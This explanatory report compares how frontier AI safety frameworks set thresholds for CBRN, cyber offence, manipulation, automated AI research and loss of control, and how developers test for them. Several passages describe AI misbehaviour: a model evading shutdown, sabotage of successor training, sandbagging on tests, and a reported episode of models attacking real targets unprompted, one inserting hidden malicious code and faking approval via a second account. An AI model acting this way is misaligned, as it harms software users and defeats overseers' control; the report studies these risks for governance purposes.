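# Coverage of specific hazards in frontier AI safety frameworks

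## What a frontier safety framework is and what it means to cover a hazard

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI company sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind uses the title Frontier Safety Framework. Most of the measures in these frameworks are voluntary, although California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frameworks from frontier developers. The frameworks deal with a short list of extreme harms, such as a terrorist releasing a pathogen that a model helped to make. Companies generally handle bias, misinformation and other everyday harms under separate policies.

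### The if-then form

Most frameworks rest on a conditional promise. In the general form laid out in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs time to build them. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous requests or a limit on who may use the model.

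The same primer gives the example of capability X, the ability to advise a malicious person so well that he or she would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A description like this, paired with requirements for models that meet it, is a capability threshold. Once a model crosses this threshold, the developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The first condition is little use without the second, because a thief who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer who cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

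According to *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (Amodei, 2023), Anthropic made its promise conditional, rather than adopting the strictest safeguards immediately, because developers can predict that models will improve but are bad at predicting when a particular skill will appear. Amodei, the company's chief executive, compared this to a car industry in which any new model might turn out to have a dangerous new power. People who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive can also accept a conditional promise, because the safeguards are required only once the danger appears, and until then the company has agreed to little more than running tests.

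Much then depends on the tests. Ideally, a developer would recruit determined people with no relevant expertise, give half of them the model, and compare how many in each group managed to build the weapon. The difference would be the model's uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from it. Developers can't run this experiment because it would involve making the weapon, so they mostly use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test would probably be little help in building a weapon, but passing doesn't show that it would be much help.

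Anthropic (2026) ran into this problem. Its models began to pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous, and stronger models become available before such trials finish. The company applied the stricter safeguards anyway, as a precaution. An if-then commitment can evidently work when it is unclear whether its condition has been met, provided that the company applies the safeguard anyway, but a less cautious company could do nothing in response to the same results.

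### From one policy to twelve

The idea came from METR, a research organisation then called ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) presents such policies as a first step that companies could take themselves, and expressly not as a substitute for regulation. Anthropic (2023) put the first one into effect on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens, with stricter conditions at each level. Anthropic defined only the level of its current models and the next one up, and promised to define each later level before training models at the level below. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

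On 21 May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The policy archive AGORA holds a copy of the text, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories undertook to publish a framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. In it each company would:

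- set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable unless the company adequately mitigates them, and explain how it chose them;
- describe the safeguards that keep risk below those thresholds;
- lay down what it will do if a model reaches one, up to and including not developing or deploying the model at all;
- assign roles and responsibilities for all this.

The text contains no list of hazards. Each company decides for itself which severe risks its thresholds concern.

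Four more companies signed later. An early 2025 version of METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows six signatories with no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

### The usual hazard domains

A hazard domain is a kind of severe harm that a company treats as one category. METR found that the three most common threat models in the twelve frameworks were biological weapons, cyber offence and automated AI research. Many companies widen the biological weapons category to include chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and call it CBRN. Some frameworks also address manipulation or loss of control, and a few address harms such as large-scale unlawful discrimination.

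| Hazard domain | One concrete harm | Who or what causes it |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | A person with basic scientific training follows a model's advice and releases a pathogen | People |
| Cyber offence | Criminals use a model to attack several critical systems at once, and essential services stop | People |
| Harmful manipulation | A political operation uses a model to deceive voters on a large scale | People |
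| Automated AI research | Models speed up AI development so much that developers cannot prepare safeguards in time | Either |
| Loss of control | A model copies itself to outside servers, earns money to pay for them and evades shutdown | The model |

The last column marks a distinction that dates from the first frameworks. Anthropic separated misuse, where people use a model to cause harm on purpose, from autonomy and replication, where models could cause a catastrophe "even if no one deliberately intends to misuse them". The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats malicious use and malfunctions as separate categories. The distinction matters because the safeguards differ. Vetting customers and blocking their requests helps considerably against a would-be poisoner, but much less against a model that sabotages its developer's own research.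 To guard against that, the developer needs to monitor what the model does internally and restrict what it can access.

Some capabilities don't fit neatly into one domain. Skill at breaking into computers would be as useful to a model trying to escape its developer's control as it is to a criminal. Automated AI research doesn't fit well under either misuse or loss of control. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats it separately from misuse because it has no single path to harm and could worsen many other risks.

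Companies deliberately leave most risks off these lists. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists four features that make a risk suitable for a framework. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The model must add danger beyond what existing tools already allow, and the harm must be severe and large in scale. There must be a credible path to the harm, though it can still be unlikely. The harm must also be liable to happen too fast, or too irreversibly, for anyone to correct it afterwards.

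### Five elements of coverage

Coverage means how far a framework deals with a given hazard. The working definition used here has five elements.

1. **Name.** The company identifies the hazard in its framework.
2. **Threshold.** It describes the level of ability at which something has to change.
3. **Test.** It specifies how it will find out whether a model has reached that level.
4. **Safeguard.** It commits to particular protections once a model has done so.
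5. **Decision rule.** It states who decides whether to go ahead, and on what condition.

These are close to the five components that METR recommended in 2023: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. METR's accountability is broader than a decision rule, since it includes outside scrutiny. METR also assumed that a developer had already chosen its hazards. This report counts naming a hazard as a separate element because it is the easiest to supply, and a reader can easily mistake it for the rest.

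A framework could include the sentence "We recognise that advanced models may create risks in cyber offence, and we take these risks seriously." This invented clause names a hazard, but it doesn't define what level of ability would be too much, so no test could show that a model had reached that level. It also doesn't commit the company to any protections or require anyone to approve or refuse a release. A company could publish this clause and, without violating it, sell a model that can hack into banks unaided.

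In 2023, Anthropic set its threshold for autonomous replication at a 50% overall success rate on a set of tasks listed in an appendix. It would run tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in technique. It designed the tests to trigger before a model reached the threshold, with an intended sixfold safety margin. If a model triggered them, Anthropic would pause training until its security was strong enough that non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the weights. If a model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights and convene senior staff, including the chief executive, to decide whether to delete them. Specific numbers like these are useful because people can dispute them.

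Real clauses often fall somewhere in between. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one from a later Anthropic policy, since replaced, in which the company committed to keep a list of further capabilities that needed investigation and to continue assessing them. Anthropic added that the threshold and the required safeguards were "not clear at present". The policy therefore named the hazards on that list and promised some testing, but without a threshold, no test result could oblige the company to act.

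Some frameworks also leave out certain elements entirely. METR found that all twelve companies describe safeguards for deployment, but only nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight give conditions for halting development.

The value of any element also depends on the baseline for measuring uplift and on whether the company keeps its commitments. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic made its initial assessments against a fixed 2023 baseline, whereas Meta asked whether a model allowed anything that existing tools, including other companies' models, did not. Under Meta's approach, a threshold becomes harder to cross each time a competitor releases something dangerous, and many small increases can add up to a large one that no company has to answer for. Coverage concerns only what a company has committed to on paper, and Bengio and colleagues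 found few external assessments of compliance and no standardised audits.

### Three kinds of general commitment

A named commitment applies to one stated hazard domain, while a general commitment applies regardless of the hazard. There are three kinds of general commitment.

With **a trigger on overall capability**, the company acts when its models become powerful enough in general. The clearest current example is the automated research threshold in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up to about double its previous rate for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Automated AI research is on many lists of hazards, so this could be called a named commitment. It belongs with the general ones because Anthropic recommends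 that any developer at this point make a strong argument that users, thieves, insiders and the models themselves will not cause catastrophic harm by any weapon or method. Anthropic itself plans measures such as comprehensive logging of its AI development and external review of its risk reports. A trigger of this kind protects against a specific hazard only if models do not gain the relevant dangerous skill before they reach the general threshold.

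**Some triggers are set by the size of the harm.** A company or legislator decides how much damage would be too much, whatever the cause. Anthropic wrote in 2023 of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while California's statute starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or a billion dollars in damage. The version of Anthropic's policy in force since July 2026 gives no figure. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples.

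A limit on harm is easy to justify, since harm is what everyone is trying to prevent. It is much harder to apply to a model that nobody has released yet. Anterola and colleagues show what the calculation would involve. For each route to harm,

expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* the damage from each success. The harm due to AI is the figure with the model minus the figure without it, added up over all the routes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at $5 million each and a model raises their success rate from 2% to 3%. Expected harm goes from $100 million to $150 million, and the model accounts for $50 million. Every input belongs to a particular hazard. For cyber offence Anterola and colleagues could fill in the formula only with provisional estimates of their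 own, and for biological weapons they judged the evidence too thin to support a number. A company that promises to stay below some level of harm, of whatever origin, therefore still has to study the hazards one at a time to know whether it is keeping the promise. Many frameworks do not get that far: the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that they often lack an explicit link between capabilities and real-world impact.

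**A duty to search for unlisted risks.** The company promises to look for dangers that it has not yet named. The Seoul signatories affirmed that they would test their models for "severe and novel threats". The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers study how people use models after release or consult experts from fields outside the current list, and that the four features above then help them decide whether a new risk should be formally included. A hazard found this way is a candidate for a named commitment, but until the company acts on the finding, the hazard is in much the same position as cyber offence in the invented clause.

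Most frameworks combine named and general commitments, and nobody seriously proposes naming every conceivable harm. The dispute is about hazards already known to be severe, with cyber offence as the leading example. If a company sets no threshold for such a hazard, the question is whether its general commitments will reliably lead it to run the tests, add the safeguards and make the decision that a threshold would have required, all before the model is in use.

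## Which hazards company frameworks name, and how the lists changed

Most companies that publish a frontier safety framework set a threshold for biological weapons, and most also set one for cyber offence. Some also set thresholds for automated AI research, a few deal with loss of control, and Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic, which published the first framework, is now the main exception on cyber offence. It has thresholds for four hazards, none of which covers a criminal using a model to attack computer systems.

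### The lists side by side

In the table, "threshold" means the company describes a level of ability or bad behaviour at which something has to change. "Research only" means the company studies the hazard within its framework but has not set a threshold. "Absent" means it does neither, though it may handle the hazard under other policies.

| Company and version | CBRN | Cyber offence | Harmful manipulation | Automated AI research | Loss of control |
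|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Threshold (chemical and biological only) | Absent | Absent | Threshold | Threshold |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Threshold (chemical and biological); research only (radiological and nuclear) | Threshold | Absent | Threshold | Research only |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Research only |
| Meta, February 2025 | Threshold (chemical and biological only) | Threshold | Absent | Absent | Absent |
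| xAI, August 2025 | Threshold (behaviour) | Threshold (behaviour) | Absent | Absent | Threshold (behaviour) |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Threshold | Threshold | Absent | Threshold | Absent |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Threshold | Threshold | Absent | Threshold | Absent |
| Cohere, 2025 | Absent | Named, no threshold | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy on 2 December 2026. The other rows describe texts from 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so those rows show what each company had promised by the date given, but may not show what it promises now. OpenAI still seemed to be using its cyber threshold in August 2026. It was slowing the release of its model Astra that month because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).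 "Critical" is the higher of OpenAI's two levels.

Of the seven large developers in the table, only Anthropic has no cyber threshold. It is also the only one whose threshold for loss of control depends on both what a model can do and what it has access to. xAI sets limits on behaviour. A model should answer fewer than one in twenty dangerous requests and lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. A model with extraordinary hacking skills could pass if it reliably refused to help criminals. Reliable refusal is worth requiring, but xAI would learn little from it about the damage the model could do if someone stole it and trained the refusals away.

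Microsoft does not list loss of control separately, but it tracks "advanced autonomy", which includes AI research, so it would probably notice some of the skills involved. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, is the outlier because it concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory output, and sets no capability thresholds. NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also releases models, is unusual too, because it lists large-scale unlawful discrimination alongside CBRN, cyber offence and manipulation.

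### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic pairs each of its thresholds with measures it plans to take itself and measures it recommends to the whole industry. It expects to carry out its own plans whatever its competitors do. It does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if others don't, because it believes the world could end up less safe if one careful developer paused while others carried on. Crossing a threshold therefore has a weaker effect than it had in 2023. Anthropic now promises to delay a model only if the model is past the automated research threshold and either Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors or all competitors with comparable models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. It says it may pause in other circumstances too.

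Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it. The company promises to maintain or improve the protections it already applies to these models, including classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, controls on which trusted users can get an exemption, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers. The matching recommendation is for developers to make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the developer's products or by stealing its weights.

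A separate threshold covers novel weapons that could cause an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic sees scarce expertise as the main barrier to making these weapons, and thinks perhaps a few hundred people in the world have enough of it. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of those people, for everything from designing the agent to spreading it. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. It judges the model against a world that has only the best models of 2023.

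Anthropic rewrote this threshold in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". The earlier wording, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), covered any significant help to such a team, but only with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The new wording includes less damaging weapons but counts a narrower kind of help. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), considers replacing scarce experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one. A model might speed up a hundred routine steps without replacing any one specialist, and it is not obvious that this would count.

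Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings depends on how people use a model as well as on its abilities. A model crosses it if people rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and if it has at least a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the model could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic is thinking mainly of AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Its own plan is mostly to report on the models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall level of risk.

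Anthropic's framework covers automated research in any field where rapid progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons development. For now, Anthropic tests only for automated AI research, which is easier to assess and could quickly bring on all the other threats. A model crosses the threshold by replacing Anthropic's researchers or by helping to double the pace of AI progress.

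The doubling is more demanding than it sounds. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient. The combined gain is

3 × 3 = 9.

Twice the rate of progress means two normal years in one, so the gain has to be

9 × 9 = 81,

and not 18. The new rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. In July 2026 Anthropic added that a model does not cross the threshold merely because progress would have been much slower without it. If overall progress is steady or slowing, Anthropic reasons, the trend may well continue instead of accelerating.

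Cyber offence is covered only through the last of these thresholds, because the matching recommendation concerns all catastrophic misuse. A model that was excellent at hacking but mediocre at research would not trigger that recommendation.

### How cyber operations left Anthropic's list

Anthropic treated cyber offence as a possible source of catastrophe from the beginning. In its 2023 policy, it tentatively outlined a future safety level for models that threaten national security more than anything else does in some important field, and it gave biological weapons and cyberattacks as examples.

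In October 2024, the company put cyber operations on its list of capabilities that needed investigation but had no threshold yet. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), cyber operations is the only item on it. Anthropic defined the capability as significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks, and it undertook to do three things:

- consult experts on how models could both worsen and reduce cyber threats;
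- consider giving different users different levels of access, or releasing strong models in phases;
- test its models, either before or after deployment.

Anthropic's promise to test is weaker than it looks, because the company could keep it by testing a model the public was already using. It promised only to consider safeguards.

Anthropic wrote that it had not set a threshold because, by the time models had these skills, there might be evidence that stricter safeguards were unnecessary, for example if defenders could use the same skills. For CBRN weapons, it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate. The hazards do differ in this respect, since a company can use a model to find and fix flaws in its own software, while a city has no comparable way to protect its residents from a new pathogen. But the argument depends on defenders getting the skills first and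 using them in time, which is a reason to control when a model is released.

Anthropic said it aimed to set the cyber threshold and the safeguards in a later version of the policy. The next version, 3.0, contains neither a cyber threshold nor a list of capabilities under investigation. In its announcement of 24 February 2026, Anthropic explained that it rewrote the policy because capability levels had proved more ambiguous than it expected, governments had moved slowly, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. These are good reasons to change what follows when a model crosses a threshold, but not to remove a hazard that the company had promised to keep studying. Anthropic gave no reason for that removal in the announcement or in the policy's changelog.

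The same revision dropped radiological and nuclear weapons. Version 2.2 had two CBRN thresholds, one for helping people with basic technical training and one for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes. The revision limited both to chemical and biological weapons, again with no reason given in either place.

Anthropic had explained comparable changes before. In 2024 it turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a checkpoint, which would lead to more testing but not automatically to stricter safeguards. It had concluded that the abilities it first described did not warrant those safeguards. At the same time, it added a threshold for models that can do AI research, because they could improve AI faster than anyone could assess the dangers. In a footnote to version 2.2 of its framework, it explained that it left out persuasion because it did not yet understand the capability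 well enough to make commitments about it.

### What the Risk Reports add

Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must give the company's criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess, and must cover at least the hazards behind the four thresholds. Anthropic could therefore add a chapter on cyber offence without amending its policy.

The first Risk Report, from February 2026, contains the nearest thing to an explanation of why the list is short. Anthropic argued there that if it concentrated on a few risks it would develop more robust safeguards, some of which would carry over to other risks, whereas it would spread itself thin by analysing many more. It mentioned cyberattacks as a subject for its threat intelligence researchers, who monitor how people use AI models in attacks so that the company can develop defences. It gives priority to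 a threat according to:

- how likely and how damaging the harm would be, taken together;
- whether AI clearly adds to the danger from other technologies and from background conditions;
- whether the scenario is credible in the light of history, with lower priority for attacks that have been rare or less damaging, unless AI is likely to change the pattern;
- some further considerations, including how far work on this threat would help with others, and how hard it would be to see the threat coming and respond.

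In its chapters on the chosen threats, Anthropic explained how they meet these criteria. Cyber offence has no chapter, so readers have to work out whether it would meet them. Criminals and states have attacked computers for decades without causing a catastrophe on the scale Anthropic has in mind, which is some evidence that it would not. Victims also tend to notice attacks eventually and can often recover, while a pathogen may have spread widely before anyone identifies it.

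But the exception for changed patterns could easily apply to models that find flaws faster than people can repair them. Work on cyber offence would also help with loss of control, because the two hazards involve some of the same skills. The criteria could support either including or excluding cyber offence, so Anthropic has more to explain than if the criteria clearly ruled it out.

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic keeps the same four threat models and rates none of them above "low". A security blogger points out in a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), that cyber offence has no chapter, rating or threshold in the report, even though it is the largest cause of change in the document.

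In the clearest example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times between 25 and 28 July 2026. It used several models, removed their normal safeguards and deliberately allowed internet access. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 separate actions against real targets. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and an OpenAI model took two. In the most serious case, an agent offered an open-source software project a genuine bug fix with malicious code hidden inside it, then used a second account to make it look as if someone else had approved the change.

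Largely because of this episode, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", although it thought its formal arguments probably still supported the lower rating. It could cover the episode in the misalignment chapter because no one had told the models to attack those targets. If a paying customer had ordered the same attack, the harm might have been identical, but none of the four threat models would have covered it.

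According to the same commentary, Anthropic also kept Mythos 5 from general release because of its offensive cyber skills, as it had done with Claude Mythos Preview. It is moving towards keeping customer data for 30 days on its most capable models, partly because a hacking campaign can consist of many requests that each look harmless. When it checks whether a competitor could copy dangerous skills by training on Claude's outputs, it measures cyber offence alongside coding and biology. However, Anthropic has not published in advance a level of cyber capability at which it would have to take these steps.

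Mowshowitz finds the omission odd. He understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but he thinks that in practice a company needs to deal with them. Anthropic seems to agree in its proposed framework for regulating developers, which gives priority to four kinds of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate or amplify the other three. It is hard to see why cyber offence would be catastrophic enough for a law but not for the company's own policy. One possible answer is that Anthropic deals with legal definitions of catastrophe in a separate compliance framework, but that does not explain why it would rank the hazards differently in its regulatory proposal and its own policy.

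### OpenAI and Google DeepMind on manipulation

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. In April 2025 OpenAI split its list into "tracked" and "research" categories. The tracked categories, which have thresholds, are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The research categories cover hazards that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. OpenAI promises further work on threat models and measurement for these hazards but sets no thresholds for them.

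OpenAI split its old autonomy category. AI self-improvement became a tracked category, while four related abilities moved to the research list: working independently over long periods, replicating without human help, hiding abilities during tests, and undermining safeguards. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research list. Anthropic removed these weapons from its own list ten months later, but OpenAI at least left a public reminder that it should keep studying them.

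Persuasion, which used to be a category, is on neither list. In the 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI rated the model "medium" for persuasion and "low" for everything else. OpenAI said it would handle the risk outside the framework, through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. These measures limit what people may do with a model, and none of them depends on how persuasive the model is. Even if a new model were far more persuasive than the last, the framework would not require OpenAI to protect it any better.

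Google DeepMind instead expanded its list. Its first framework, in May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. In February 2025, shortly before other companies narrowed their biosecurity coverage, it widened its own to CBRN and began to treat deceptive behaviour by models as a separate problem. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. DeepMind said the threshold applies its earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people and how to evaluate this.

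OpenAI and DeepMind made opposite decisions, within five months, about whether persuasion belongs in a framework for severe harm. OpenAI had published criteria for making that decision. Neither company disputed that models can persuade people.

### The criteria for admitting a hazard

OpenAI requires a hazard to pass five tests before it becomes a tracked category. Meta had published four of these tests, in very similar terms, two months earlier. The tests resemble the features the Frontier Model Forum looks for but are more exact.

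| Test | What it requires | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | There is an identifiable causal path from the model to the harm; Meta also wants a scenario that it can simulate | Both |
| Measurable | Testers have, or could build, evaluations that closely track the potential for the harm | OpenAI |
| Severe | For OpenAI, thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage; for Meta, a catastrophic outcome on a large scale | Both |
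| Net new | Existing tools do not allow the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or by that kind of attacker | Both |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People suffer the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right | Both |

OpenAI suggests judging whether a risk is "net new" against the tools available in 2021. Unlike Meta's, this baseline stays fixed when competitors release new models.

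Both companies exclude harmful manipulation, but the tests leave much of that decision to judgement. For example, it is plausible that a foreign government could use a model to hold private, personalised conversations with ten million voters in the month before an election. Despite the long history of propaganda, this harm would also be net new, because the net-new test explicitly includes scale and cost, and no government in 2021 could have afforded ten million skilled conversations.

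Severity is harder to judge. Most people would call a stolen election a very serious harm, but it doesn't directly kill anyone and has no obvious dollar cost. To reach OpenAI's figures, an assessor would have to include later consequences, perhaps a war or an economic crisis, and each extra step would make the causal path less certain. The result on the last test is also mixed. Persuasion takes time, opponents can reply, and a court might order a new vote, but a government that has taken office is difficult to remove.

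Measurability is probably the biggest obstacle to tracking persuasion. Researchers can measure how far a conversation with a model shifts someone's opinion, but OpenAI's test requires an evaluation that tracks the potential for severe harm. A model might move opinions by several points in an experiment and have almost no effect in a campaign where voters also listen to their families and the other side uses a model too. On these criteria, OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion is defensible. Its decision not to make persuasion a research category is less so, because that category is meant for hazards that might cause severe harm but don't meet all the criteria.

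Requiring that a hazard be measurable can exclude dangerous hazards that nobody knows how to test for. Some, such as a model's ability to hide what it can do, are inherently hard to test for. But a threshold without a test is close to useless. DeepMind set a threshold for manipulation while the science was still developing, whereas OpenAI waits for the science first. DeepMind's approach is more likely to result in an empty promise, but it at least obliges the company to keep looking for a test.

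None of this helps explain why Anthropic's policy omits cyber offence. OpenAI and Meta both found that cyber offence met their criteria for inclusion, and it is particularly easy to measure. A tester can give a model a copy of a real network and see whether it breaks in, without the dangerous proxies and long laboratory trials that make biological weapons so hard to assess.

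## What an explicit commitment on cyber offence contains

OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have each described a level of hacking ability at which they would add safeguards. They differ on who the attacker is, what to compare the model with and how much damage has to be possible, so a model could cross one company's threshold and stay below another's. All five also have to deal with the fact that many of the people who ask a model to find security flaws want to fix them. This difficulty is much milder for biological weapons.

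### Who attacks, compared with what, and how badly

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the search for flaws that attackers could use. A model is Critical if, with tools but no human help, it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-protected critical systems. A zero-day exploit is a working way to take advantage of a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model is also Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* also has risk tiers for cyber offence, as well as for harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework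 leaves out.

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a single level for cyber offence. A model reaches it by giving "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". This version introduced lower levels for CBRN and misalignment, to catch harm that is significant but not severe, but not for cyber offence.

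Meta describes outcomes instead of abilities, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) quotes three of them. The best known is "automated end-to-end compromise of a best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment", for example a fully updated company network that requires a second login step for all users. The others are finding and exploiting critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them, and causing widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud.

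| Threshold | Attacker | Baseline | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone, or the model alone | "Existing bottlenecks"; tools of 2021 for the category as a whole | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI, Critical | Anyone, or the model alone | As for High, but the threat must also lack a ready precedent | As for High |
| Google | Anyone | A world without generative AI | "Severe scale", with no figure in the threshold |
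| Meta | Anyone | Existing tools, including other companies' models | A catastrophic outcome on a large scale |
| Amazon | A person with roughly undergraduate knowledge of hacking | Other public research and tools | No level of harm, only "high-value" flaws |
| Microsoft, High | A person of low to medium skill | None in the wording | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure |

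For biological weapons, OpenAI specifies an attacker who is a novice with basic technical training, and Google specifies attackers with low to medium resources. It makes sense to leave the attacker unspecified for cyber offence, because a capable model can carry out the attack itself, possibly against its developer's wishes. This also makes testing easier, since a tester needs only a model and a target, whereas Amazon's threshold depends on what a moderately skilled person could do with the model's help.

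If a new model let complete beginners extort money from thousands of small businesses that hadn't updated their software, OpenAI would probably rate it High, because it would remove an obstacle to attacking at scale. Amazon's threshold wouldn't apply, because nobody would have discovered a new flaw. Meta's outcome wouldn't apply either, because it involves breaking into a well-protected corporate network. Google's classification would depend on whether the losses added up to severe harm, which would require an estimate of the number of victims. Google's wording is the hardest of these to apply, because no test result can show by itself that a model has reached the level. Meta's is the easiest, because a model either breaks into the network or doesn't, but a model could do a great deal of damage to weaker targets before it was able to do that.

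Google can also use a less strict baseline for release decisions than for its threshold. It decides whether a model has reached the threshold by comparing it with a world without generative AI, but when deciding whether to release the model, it may consider what other public models can do. If a competitor has already released a similar model with weak safeguards, Google can conclude that its own release would add little risk.

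### How developers test for the threshold

OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding serious flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) matches each skill with a test.

Capture-the-flag tasks test whether a model can find and exploit flaws. The tester hides a piece of text inside a deliberately vulnerable system, and the model passes if it retrieves the text. Scoring can be automated, so a developer can run many tasks with little effort and compare models. But the system is known to contain a flaw, which makes the task simpler than a real attack, and the model's training data may have included a published solution.

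A high score can also come from persistence. OpenAI ran each task 16 times and reported success over sets of 12 attempts, where one success was enough. If a model has probability *p* of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in 12 is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹².

A model that succeeds one time in five has about a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 independent attempts. This figure helps estimate what a patient attacker could eventually get out of the model, but it is a poor guide to reliability. To measure reliability, OpenAI scored the model on single attempts at CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications. CVE-Bench doesn't cover flaws in operating systems, which tend to matter more to attackers.

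A simulated network, or cyber range, tests whether a model can complete an attack with many stages. OpenAI's simulated networks had no defenders to notice an intruder and respond. They also lacked much of the clutter of a real network, which made the best route easier to find. A model that succeeds can evidently link the stages, but it might still fail against an alert security team.

The most direct test of vulnerability discovery is to give a model widely used software and see whether it finds flaws that nobody knew about. The model can't succeed by recalling a published solution, because none exists. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company's experts gave its Astra model a browser's source code and some common research tools, then supervised it without offering any ideas. Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts found that this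 copy of the browser lacked some of the public release's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the public release in another 12 hours. It also defeated an operating system's protections within 12 hours. Such tests take a lot of expert time, so a developer can try only a few targets. A failure is also hard to interpret, because a longer run or a better prompt might have succeeded.

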